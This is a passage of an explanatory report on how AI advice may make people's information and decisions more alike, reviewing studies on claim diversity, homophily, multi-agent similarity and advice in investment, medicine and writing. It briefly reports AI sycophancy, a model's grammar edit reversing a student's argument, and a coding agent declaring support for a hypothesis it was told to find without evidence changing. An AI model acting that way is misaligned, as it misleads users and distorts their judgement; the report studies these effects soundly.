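Models that use similar metaphors may still state different facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims a model makes about a subject. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo (late 2022) to GPT-5 (2025) and included several generations of Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

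Another language model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Wright and colleagues then calculated an effective number of claims for each model and topic. This number is 100 if a model makes 100 different claims equally often, and much lower if it makes a few of them most of the time.

Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This doesn't contradict the repetitive metaphors, because the study varied the wording of each request and counted facts. A model can state many different facts about time and still compare it to a river whenever someone asks for a metaphor.

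Even so, the top web pages in a Google search contained more varied claims than any model produced. The effective number was 3,110 for up to 40 pages per topic, about 19% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Wright and colleagues consider this difference a minimum, because their method tended to understate the diversity of the search results.

The comparison covers what each source could offer, which may differ a lot from what one user sees, since few people read 40 web pages about one topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways. It counts false claims as well as true ones, so a higher number isn't always better.

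Models made more varied claims when the researchers gave them passages from search results. The effective number for an average model rose from about 940 to 1,600. Large models made less varied claims than small ones, perhaps because they memorise more and repeat the same well-known facts. The manager might therefore get more reliable answers but fewer unusual facts from a large model.

She might also miss facts recorded only in Polish. Wright and colleagues compared models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers reflected significantly more of what the English articles contained. The local-language articles had no significant advantage for any country.

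### Why models become alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same facts and the same falsehoods. Begin and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge explains why errors correlated at 0.40 between different models. This is plausible, but hard questions could produce a similar correlation. Developers also often adapt an existing model instead of building their own, so two assistants with different names may be built on the same model.

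Shared text can't fully explain why one model repeats itself. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code it had learned from, and that code from models trained on people's preferences was even less varied. This fits the Tülu 3 results.

But those results concern copies of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. It could make them more alike if companies ask their raters to reward the same things, such as a cautious tone or a balanced list of options, or less alike if companies reward different things. To test this, researchers would need to measure how similar several companies' models are before and after preference training.

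Models may also learn from each other. Some developers deliberately train a model on another model's answers, and others collect AI-written text along with the rest of the web. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and AI-written text as possible reasons why different models used the same phrases, but they didn't test either explanation.

Wright and colleagues warn that web search may stop making models' claims more varied if AI-written text comes to dominate the search results.

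## How does similarity to an AI differ from demographic similarity between people?

Long before chatbots existed, people narrowed their information by asking others like themselves. The oven-maker's manager might discuss her doubts about Poland with an engineer of her own age who studied at the same university. Their resemblance is an example of demographic similarity, which is similarity in age, sex, ethnicity, class, education or origin. Sociologists know a lot about its effects, but not all of their findings apply to an AI that resembles its user.

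### Why similar people end up talking

In *Birds of a Feather* (2001), McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook reviewed the research on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and found it in marriage, friendship, work, advice and even casual contact. Ethnicity divided Americans' networks the most. In a national survey from the 1980s, only 8% of adults who discussed important matters with at least two people named someone of another race. The networks were less than a seventh as racially mixed as they would have been if people had chosen their confidants at random.

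Homophily can arise even if nobody prefers similar people. If nine in ten of the manager's colleagues are men, she will mostly ask men for advice, whatever her preferences. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and they call any further similarity inbreeding homophily. Inbreeding homophily can come from preference or from departments, clubs and neighbourhoods that bring similar people together.

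Homophily affects what people know because facts travel through personal contacts. If bakers mostly talk to bakers and engineers to engineers, news that Polish bakeries lease their ovens may have to pass through many people before it reaches an engineer who makes ovens. Contacts between dissimilar people also tend to end sooner.

But people who are alike in one way often differ in another. McPherson and colleagues report that ties between co-workers are more mixed in race and religion than ties formed elsewhere, though less mixed in sex and education. Families include people of different ages and sexes, and relatives can disagree more than friends usually do because family ties are harder to break. The manager's brother may share her ethnicity and upbringing and still disagree with her about nearly everything to do with debt.

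### Close contacts and new information

Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, used e-mails from an executive recruiting firm to test whether people get most of their new information from contacts outside their own circle. They called a recruiter's network diverse if the contacts had few links to each other and occupied different positions in the firm. This definition covers only network structure, so a recruiter whose contacts were all 50-year-old men could still have a diverse network.

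The more diverse a recruiter's network became, the less the recruiter communicated with each contact. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity was associated with a 21% fall in this "bandwidth". A one-standard-deviation increase in bandwidth was associated with 0.35 standard deviations more new information in total, compared with 0.07 for diversity. Diversity was more strongly associated with the variety of topics (0.15, compared with 0.085 for bandwidth).

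A close contact can provide more news than a distant one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manager exchanges 200 messages a year with her sales director, and one in 20 contains something new to her. She exchanges ten with her friend in Kraków, and half of them contain something new. She learns ten new things from the sales director and five from her friend, although each message from Kraków is ten times as likely to contain something new.

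Aral and Van Alstyne also found that frequent contact was most valuable when the contacts covered many topics and their information changed quickly. Diverse contacts were less of an advantage when they all had similar information. These findings are associations in one firm's e-mail, so they don't prove that writing to someone more often would produce the same gain.

A chatbot doesn't fit this trade-off neatly, because the manager can talk to it all day, as she can with a close colleague, even though it isn't part of her circle. However, Aral and Van Alstyne argue that close contacts are useful partly because they know what to volunteer. The accountant might mention Austria without being asked, whereas a chatbot usually waits for a question.

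### When similarity between people costs something

Knowing the same facts is only one way similar people can worsen each other's decisions. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016), in *The Cost of Friendship*, found that venture capitalists with similar backgrounds were more likely to invest together, and that these joint investments were less likely to succeed. In experimental markets, Levine and colleagues (2014) found that prices were further from the assets' true value when the traders all had the same ethnicity. They attribute this to traders placing too much confidence in the decisions of people like themselves. If so, ethnic similarity did harm by making traders less critical, even though ethnicity had no bearing on the assets' value.

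Demographic traits are a rough guide to what people know. Two accountants of different ages and ethnicities may have the same blind spots if they trained at the same firm. Two sisters may know very different things if one has spent ten years in Warsaw. A manager who picks demographically varied advisers may therefore get more scrutiny but not many more facts.

Some simulations suggest that homophily can help diverse groups. *Talk Less to Strangers* (2024) simulated teams of six agents, split into two groups of three, that had to choose the best of three options. At the start, the members of each group all knew the same three arguments for their group's favourite, which was never the best option. The other 12 arguments, including all those for the best option, were scattered among individual agents. The agents took turns passing one argument to one team-mate until everyone agreed.

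If the agents picked team-mates at random, 40% of arguments would stay within the sender's own group, because two of the five possible recipients belonged to it. At a high level of homophily, about 93% would. This increase in homophily raised the share of teams that chose the best option from 51% to 71% when one group had enough arguments to identify it alone, but only from 34% to 40% when the groups needed each other's arguments.

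Homophily helped because it stopped one group from quickly talking the other into the second-best option. The discussion lasted longer, which gave the scattered arguments time to come out. But on easy tasks, where one group favoured the best option from the start, homophily slightly lowered the share of teams that chose correctly, from 95% to 88%.

The simulated teams could keep talking until they agreed, for up to 5,000 exchanges. Real management meetings have limited time, so the manager's team might be isolated without having the long discussion that made isolation useful.

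In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin show that a little pressure to conform can make homophily harmful. Their simulated agents repeatedly chose between two options, which succeeded 49.9% and 50% of the time, and shared the results with their contacts. Agents who were eight times as likely to have links within their own group as outside it learned faster than agents in random networks with the same overall density of links, but they were no more likely to settle on the better option in the long run.

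The researchers then gave the agents a slight tendency to copy members of their own group. With 40 agents, everyone ended up choosing the better option in about 90% of the simulations with random networks, but in only 60% of those with strongly homophilic ones. Agents in homophilic networks had fewer contacts from the other group to weaken the pressure to conform.

### What changes when the adviser is an AI

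People come to resemble each other through the places where they grew up, studied and worked, so those who are alike in one way tend to be alike in others. One of the manager's old classmates probably had the same teachers and textbooks as she did, and may have learned the same outdated rule about export finance. A single instruction, by contrast, can make an AI similar to its user in one respect. If she tells a chatbot to be as cautious as she is, it will still have learned from texts about Polish tax law that neither she nor her classmate has read.

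An AI that resembles its user may therefore narrow her information less than a similar person would, because it can share her outlook and still know facts she doesn't. She loses this advantage if the AI chooses which facts to mention based on her outlook.

Demographic similarity is also easier to notice. If the manager's three closest advisers are all engineers in their fifties, she can notice and look for someone with a different background. But she can't see what a chatbot learned in training, and she may not remember what it has stored about her. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described sycophantic chatbots as objective.

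People can misjudge each other's views as well. McPherson and colleagues note that friends tend to assume they agree because they avoid the subjects on which they don't. If the manager asks her similar-looking friends about those subjects, she may therefore hear more varied views than she expects. Two chatbots, by contrast, may be more alike than she would expect from their different names.

Visible differences between people may also put them on their guard. *Talk Less to Strangers* cites research suggesting that such differences can improve a group's decisions even when they are unrelated to what its members know. A chatbot has no age or ethnicity, so it gives users no such reason to be sceptical, although they may be wary of it because it is a machine.

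People who have been through the same event can still know different things about it. Suppose a manager and her accountant both worry about repair costs because they were there when their company's Austrian expansion lost money. He saw the invoices while she was talking to customers, so he can tell her things she didn't know. A chatbot that has stored her worry may repeat it convincingly, but it has no experience of the expansion to add, so its agreement on this point is no evidence that she is right.

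An AI can also imitate people whose experience it lacks. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence that models told to answer as a member of some group often produce an outsider's stereotype. One model, asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the US–Mexican border. If the manager asked a chatbot to respond as a Kraków baker, it might similarly talk a lot about bread and never mention leasing.

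An AI can become more like its user much faster than a person can. Most demographic traits change slowly or not at all. Even opinions and habits may spread between friends less than they seem to. McPherson and colleagues cite long-term studies of teenagers in which friends behaved alike mainly because they had chosen friends who were already like them, and less because they had influenced each other. A chatbot can move towards its user's opinion within one conversation and carry that change into the next.

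Fazelpour and Rubin compared a fixed form of trust with one that adapts. In the fixed version, agents always gave evidence from the other group a low weight, such as a tenth of the weight they gave to evidence from their own. In the adaptive version, they trusted contacts who had made the same choices as they had:

trust in a contact = rounds in which both chose the same option / all rounds so far

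Adaptive trust was worse for small groups. In random networks of ten agents without any pressure to conform, 32% of the simulations with adaptive trust ended with the agents split into camps with opposing opinions, compared with 4% of those with fixed trust. An agent with few contacts could soon stop listening to the only ones who disagreed with it, and then hear only evidence that confirmed its view.

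But adaptive trust did better once there was pressure to conform. In random networks of 40 agents with the same slight pressure as before, everyone chose the better option in 94% of the simulations with adaptive trust and 84% of those with fixed trust. Adaptive trust let agents give less weight to members of their own group who disagreed with them and listen to like-minded members of the other group.

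In these simulations, agents changed how much they trusted each contact, but contacts didn't tailor their evidence to the listener, as a personalised chatbot can. If a colleague kept disagreeing with the manager, she could stop consulting them or keep hearing their objections, but a chatbot that adapts to her may stop objecting before she has to choose.

The biggest difference is the number of people who share an adviser. The accountant advises one firm, and if he is wrong about repair costs, the accountants at competing firms may be wrong in other ways. Sourati and colleagues point out that the same few models write for hundreds of millions of people. Schools, books and search engines also gave many people the same information, but people still had to interpret it themselves, whereas language models can supply the reasoning too.

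### An illustration with two groups

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether people follow their own group or one shared AI. Suppose many managers, half of them younger and half older, rate expansion abroad on a scale where positive numbers mean they favour it. The younger managers' ratings average +1 and the older managers' average −1, with a variance of 1 within each group.

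The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages. Each group's average is 1 away from the overall average of 0, so the variance between them is also 1, and the total is 2. Now suppose everyone moves halfway towards the advice they receive, which is a weight of advice of 0.5.

| Whose advice people follow | Group averages afterwards | Variance within each group | Total variance |
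|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | +1 and −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Their own group's average view | +1 and −1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| One shared AI at 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| An AI that repeats each user's own view | +1 and −1 | 1 | 2 |

If managers follow their own group, they become more like their peers, but the two groups stay as far apart as before. An older manager can still hear the case for expansion by asking a younger one. If they all follow the shared AI, the groups also move closer together, and three-quarters of the original variance disappears.

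The difference grows as people give advice more weight. A weight of w shrinks distances from the advice to 1 − w of their original size, and so shrinks the variance around it to (1 − w)². This gives:

total variance when people follow their own group = 1 + (1 − w)²

total variance when people follow one AI = 2(1 − w)²

The first total can't fall below 1, however closely people follow their own group, because the groups still differ, while the second total falls to zero if everyone adopts the AI's view completely.

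The last row of the table looks best if one measures only how varied people's views are, because the managers' views haven't changed. But the managers learned nothing, since each one's adviser gave her own opinion back to her, and she may now hold it more confidently. So a survey that found as much disagreement as before wouldn't show that people had received independent advice.

Real advice would be more complicated than the table. Personalised chatbots probably mix the last two rows, giving users some common content and adjusting some to each user. People also belong to many groups at once, and they hear arguments as well as positions.

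### Whose views do models reflect?

The AI in the table was exactly halfway between the two groups, but a real model may be closer to one of them. If the shared AI were at +1, the younger managers' average would stay at +1 while the older managers' average would move from −1 to 0. The total variance would still be 0.5, so it wouldn't show that only one group's average had moved.

Sourati and colleagues argue that general-purpose models tend to reflect Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. According to their review, models asked for opinions or expressive writing tend to produce views and styles typical of liberal, highly educated, high-income Western men. They attribute this partly to training text that overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies. Training can amplify the imbalance by favouring common patterns over rare ones.

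Researchers had GPT-3.5 answer questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral values, both of which people in many countries had already answered. The model answered 1,000 times, with a setting that made its answers vary. Its answers were closer to those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies than to those of people elsewhere, and they varied much less than people's answers did.

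The lack of variation is harder to interpret than the closeness to Western answers, because asking one model 1,000 times is a bit like asking one person 1,000 times. We wouldn't expect one person to reproduce the opinions of a whole country. More importantly, instructions often failed to correct the imbalance. Sourati and colleagues report that when researchers gave models an identity or translated the questions into a group's language, the models could express other views, but their answers often still didn't match the range of views within the group.

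GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so these results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use today. More recent evidence concerns facts instead of values. Wright and colleagues found a tilt towards English Wikipedia, but this doesn't show whose moral or political views a current model matches. Models from different countries may well differ; Sourati and colleagues mention that Qwen, a Chinese model, refused to answer politically sensitive questions.

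If models still lean this way, a general-purpose chatbot will resemble some users without any personalisation. The manager, an educated European, might see that the chatbot shares her assumptions about debt, work and family, and conclude that it has good sense. A bakery owner in rural Indonesia might find the same answers foreign. They could broaden what she knows, since her neighbours wouldn't have suggested them. But if millions of people in her position followed the same advice, their views would move towards those of people like the manager, whose own views would barely change.

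### When AIs work with each other

Companies increasingly use several AI agents together, for example one to draft a plan and another to check it. Similarity between the agents may affect the advice before a person sees it. *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) tested whether AI agents prefer contacts similar to themselves (homophily).

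Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, made more than a million choices in simulated networks that each grew from four members to 1,500. The model played each new member and was given one of that member's traits, such as being liberal or conservative. It was also given a list of 10 or 50 existing members, with each one's value for that trait and number of connections, and picked two, three or five to connect with.

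The agents favoured members who already had many connections and those who shared their assigned trait. Politics and religion split the networks most, while age and gender had more gradual effects. The researchers assigned human traits and described a growing social network in the instructions, so the models may simply have reproduced what they had learned about how people choose friends.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an AI prefers other AIs that resemble it. The closest evidence is Laurito and colleagues' finding of a preference for AI-written descriptions.

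Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) examined similarity between AI models themselves in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They wanted to know whether something comparable holds for AI to an earlier finding that friends' brains respond to videos in similar ways. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in all 276 possible pairs, including each model paired with itself.

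To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models in a pair the same texts and recorded the numbers each model calculated at every stage of processing. They then scored the pair from 0 to 1, with a higher score if texts that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. The least similar pair, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, scored 0.11, although models from the same family usually scored higher.

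The pairs then played four games that rewarded cooperation or coordination. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave its partner a one-word hint. The most similar pairs guessed an estimated 66% more words correctly than the least similar pairs.

In another game, each player received $100 and could put money into a common pot, which grew by 30% every round before the two players split it equally. Each dollar contributed returned 65 cents to each player, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, but both did better if both contributed. More similar pairs ended up with more money. They were also better at dividing a dollar without their combined demands exceeding it. The effect of similarity was much smaller in a number-guessing game where the best strategy is the same whoever the partner is.

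However, more similar pairs of models produced fewer distinct answers. In four writing tasks, including a haiku, both models brainstormed, and each then wrote its own answer after reading the combined ideas. Potter and colleagues collected ten answers and used software to count how many were really different. The effect was largest for haikus, where moving from the bottom to the top of the similarity scale was associated with 3.4 fewer distinct answers out of ten.

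Another AI model rated the quality of the answers, and its ratings showed no clear trend with similarity. Working with a dissimilar partner apparently gave the models more variety without lowering the quality of their answers. After a joint brainstorm, models with similar partners also gave answers closer to what they would have written alone, so a similar partner contributed fewer new ideas.

Similarity between models still predicted cooperation and novelty after the researchers accounted for differences in test scores, so differences in capability don't fully explain the results. Similarity was also a stronger predictor than model size or whether the models came from the same family. The link was strongest for the early stages of processing. Potter and colleagues suggest that similar models cooperate better partly because they represent the meanings of words in similar ways.

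This resembles the pattern among people, who communicate more easily with those like themselves but often hear less that is new. The causes probably differ, though. The recruiters and their close contacts had many exchanges in which to build trust and learn what the other needed to know, while two similar models can do well in the word game the first time they are paired.

Potter and colleagues didn't test whether changing a model's internal similarity affected the behaviour, so some unmeasured feature, such as shared training data, could explain both. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and larger commercial systems may behave differently.

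If the results do apply to business advice, how similar the manager's two agents for Poland should be depends on their jobs. A similar pair might divide the work with fewer misunderstandings, which would help if one agent has to turn the other's notes into a budget. But if the second agent's job is to find objections the first one missed, a less similar agent would probably do better.

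## Do people's decisions become more alike when AI advises them?

Suppose the managers of twenty firms that make ovens are considering expanding into Poland. Each could let an AI agent choose which market to enter, edit a proposal drafted by an AI, or discuss the question with a chatbot and decide for herself. The more she leaves to the AI, the more directly her decision depends on its answer. Managers who use near-identical models could therefore still reach very different decisions if they mostly decide for themselves.

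Advice can change people's decisions without making them more alike. If a chatbot persuaded every manager to budget a million euros more than she had planned, the average budget would rise, but the budgets would differ as much as before. To detect convergence, researchers must measure how much people's decisions differ from each other, but many experiments on AI advice report only the average change.

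### When the AI makes the choice

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with those of AI agents that chose on their behalf. They measured distinctiveness, which is higher when someone chooses less popular things, and diversity, which is higher when one person's choices cover a wider range.

Their first study used data from 1,000 US Facebook users who had shared their profiles for research between 2007 and 2012. The researchers took 100 pages that each user followed, paired them, and had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. They ran GPT-4o both as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalised agent, with the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at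 random.

They measured how evenly the chosen pages covered topics such as music and sport:

topical diversity = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ k

Here k is the number of topics among the user's pages and p is the share of choices under each topic. If a user's pages cover four topics, choices spread evenly over all four score 1, and choices split evenly between two of them score 0.5. A second measure of diversity was how much the typical personality of a page's followers varied from page to page.

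In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents using GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for each person. The personalised agent had a 20-line summary of the person's past messages to ChatGPT. This time, the second measure of diversity was how different the chosen items were from each other.

The table gives the agents' effects in standard deviations, relative to random picks in the Facebook study and to people's own choices in the second study.

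| | Facebook: generic agent | Facebook: personalised agent | Second study: generic agent | Second study: personalised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Second measure of diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

In both studies, the generic agent made more popular choices than the personalised one, while the personalised agent's choices covered a narrower range.

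The second study is better evidence of what delegation changes, because Matz and colleagues compared the agents' choices with people's fresh choices. In the Facebook study, users already followed both pages in each pair, and nobody asked which they preferred. They might also have favoured popular pages or returned to their favourite topics, so the agents may have chosen much as the users would have. Columbia Business School, summarising only the Facebook study, says that both kinds of agent push people towards mainstream options, but in the second study only the generic agent did.

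However, distinctiveness doesn't measure how much people's choices overlap. The researchers took the popularity of films, books and podcasts from outside sources, so if an agent picked the same obscure documentary for all 348 people, each would score as highly distinctive. The personalised agent's high score therefore doesn't show that it kept people's choices different. People with unusual tastes also weren't generally more likely to get unusual selections from their agents. Agents tracked these differences in taste better if they had seen the person's earlier choices in the same catalogue and picked everything at once, but using those earlier choices also narrowed the selections.

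AI had much less effect when people did the choosing. Before the agents made their selections, participants had browsed the catalogues in a random order, an order chosen by a generic version of ChatGPT, or an order personalised for them. The three groups' choices didn't differ significantly in distinctiveness or diversity, except for a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders. But sorting a list is a weak form of advice, because participants could still see all 150 items and the AI gave them no reasons to prefer one.

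People also delegate whole analyses to AI agents, and these analyses can be quite varied. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task 20 times each to two AI agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5). They compared the results with those of 20 human teams picked at random.

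Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods and Claude Code exceeded it. Both agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human teams' estimates, and every group most often found no clear effect.

Agents that each try many methods may still not differ from one another, since 20 agents could all try the same 50 methods. The runs showed some signs of uniformity. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, the main alternative. Both agents also differed from the human teams when combining several survey questions into one scale, apparently because the agents chose a more uniform set of questions.

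The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their estimates. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared support rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. If the twenty managers all asked an agent to make the case for Poland, they might get twenty different analyses that all recommended Poland.

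### Accepting the default answer

People may accept an AI's standard answer because explaining what they want takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this mathematically. The AI knows how tastes vary in the population but not what a particular user wants. She can tell it as much as she likes, but each detail takes effort. She chooses the option that minimizes the sum of her effort and the mismatch between the result and her taste.

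A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose tastes lie along a scale, such as how formal a business proposal should sound, and the AI's default is at zero. A proposal lowers the user's payoff by the square of its distance from her taste. Explaining her taste to the AI lowers her payoff by 3 and halves the distance, while writing the proposal herself lowers it by 12 and produces exactly what she wants.

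| Distance of her taste from the default | Cost of accepting the default | Cost of explaining | Cost of writing it herself | Distance of the result from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 3.25 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | **7** | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 64 | 19 | **12** | 8 |

The first user accepts the AI's default, the second tells the AI what she prefers, and the third doesn't use the AI. The second user's result ends up furthest from her taste. Castro and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model: people whose tastes fall between the most common and the most extreme "lose their voice" the most.

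The results also vary less than the tastes do. With one user at each of these distances on either side of the default, the variance is 27 for the tastes and about 23 for the results. If developers train the next AI on these results, it will underestimate how much people's tastes vary, and users with unusual tastes will have to work harder to steer it. Castro and colleagues call the possible outcome a "death spiral", but they also find that users can slow it by explaining more about what they want or by giving up on the AI. Variety can then recover for a while before it falls again.

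An AI's slanted default affects what users produce even if they try to correct it. Some slants do more harm than others. For example, an AI that ignores unusual tastes is much worse for the people who have them and only slightly better for everyone else.

Castro and colleagues assume that users know what they want and that the AI's output is good enough to use. These assumptions fit drafting a proposal better than making the decision behind it, since the manager asks about Poland because she doesn't know the answer. But effort could still matter, because managers who type one short question will probably get the standard answer, while one who takes the time to describe an earlier failure in Austria may get a different one.

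### Writing and ideas

Much of the early evidence that AI makes people more alike came from studies of writing. Castro and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help made short stories more creative but more similar to each other. Later studies reported a similar loss of variety in brainstorming. These experiments mostly used models that are now old.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what people argue as well as how they write. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. Heavy use of the AI was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use it heavily, so people who had no strong opinion may have left more of the writing to the AI.

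Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. They gave the same first drafts and feedback to three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were small and took the essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. A model could change an essay's argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the disadvantages, and a model's grammar edit reversed the claim.

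Similar texts don't necessarily mean similar decisions. Two managers could submit proposals with the same headings and similar wording, with one recommending Poland and the other recommending that the firm stay in its home country. Twenty very different proposals could also all recommend Warsaw. Experiments on essays also provide little evidence of what writers would do if they had to live with their conclusions.

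Results on ideas are more relevant to decisions, because people can choose only from the options they have thought of. If an AI suggests the same four ways of entering Poland to all twenty managers, most of them may never consider a fifth. Choosing a research topic is also a decision, and Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Hao and colleagues in which AI increased individual scientists' output and citations but narrowed the range of topics that scientists studied as a group.

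In peer review, the text a reviewer writes is part of the decision. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 and found that AI had written or heavily edited about 21% of them. The AI-written reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and put less weight on how clear and significant the research was. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference. Higher scores also aren't necessarily more similar. But if many reviewers adopt the same criteria, then when one undervalues a paper, another is less likely to see its merits.

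### Investment and other economic decisions

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on simulated returns. Each participant then saw one of two randomly assigned AI recommendations and could revise their portfolio. The more aggressive recommendation, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 30% of the money into one very risky product, while the more conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 5% there.

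After the two groups received advice from different models, the gap between their average portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the models' recommendations. The groups had started out similar, so the advice made them less alike. This eases the worry that all investors will end up with the same portfolio, but only if people use models that disagree.

If everyone who saw the same recommendation moved exactly 37% of the way towards it, the differences between their decisions would shrink to 63% of their original size. The real differences probably shrank less, because 19% of participants didn't revise at all and others made changes that the AI hadn't suggested.

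Overconfidence may have preserved some of the variety. In the experiment, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who mistakenly believed this revised their portfolios as much as others did, but less of their revision was towards the AI's recommendation.

In their spring 2024 experiment, Choi and colleagues showed everyone in a group the same portfolio, but real users of one model might not all get the same advice. When the researchers asked each model the same question 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o gave its most common one 16 times.

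In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions and had no chatbot made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

The effect on total variety must be smaller than that if people who lean the same way continue to differ as much as before. When half the participants lean each way, the variance between the two groups is the square of half the gap:

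without the chatbot: (1.03 / 2)² ≈ 0.27

with the chatbot: (0.81 / 2)² ≈ 0.16

The researchers expressed choices in standard deviations, so the total variance without a chatbot is 1. The variance would therefore fall by about 10%, and the standard deviation by about 5%. This estimate is rough, because the advice could also have made people who leaned the same way more or less alike. But it suggests that a few minutes of advice from an ordinary chatbot leaves most of the differences between people in place.

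### Doctors' decisions

Doctors often disagree about a case, whereas a language model tends to repeat its answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 models on the same clinical decisions, ten times each. In the typical case, 11 of the models gave the same answer every time, while physicians' disagreement was equivalent to a 72–28 split. Similarly, in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings varied only about 40 to 50% as much as physicians'.

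These comparisons show how much disagreement could disappear if doctors left such decisions to a single model, but doctors who only consult a model can still overrule it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model's help, and the help raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. Physicians who were wrong switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right, and physicians who were right kept their own answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong.

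The physicians kept their own correct answers only 35% of the time when the model's wrong answer came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Suppose 14 of 20 doctors would diagnose a patient correctly on their own, and all 20 see the same wrong answer from a model. At these rates, about 13 would still be right if the answer had no supporting citation, but only about five would be if it had one, so a single mistake could turn a correct majority into a wrong one. The rates are averages over many questions, and the answers with citations may also have been more plausible in other ways.

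AI can also reduce the errors that people share. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis with an AI that makes predictions. Even without the AI, people's errors overlapped a lot. Majority votes in simulated groups were right 70.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% if people's errors had been independent.

A score for shared errors was 47 among people who had no AI, 41 among those who had used it only in training, and 26 among those who could use it while making their diagnoses. Fewer shared errors don't necessarily mean more independent judgement, because people who make fewer mistakes also have fewer to share. But a patient whose cancer most doctors would have missed is better off if an AI helps them all to see it.

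### Moral choices and values

Experiments differ on whether AI must give reasons to sway people's moral judgements. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people followed ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five even when it gave no argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's answers had little influence unless it also gave its reasoning.

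People may be harder to persuade when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, researchers asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery win they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the average amount people gave. Their decisions could still have become more alike if generous people gave less after the conversation and less generous people gave more.

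In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested directly whether people became more alike. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, participants either talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed AI-generated text. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything.

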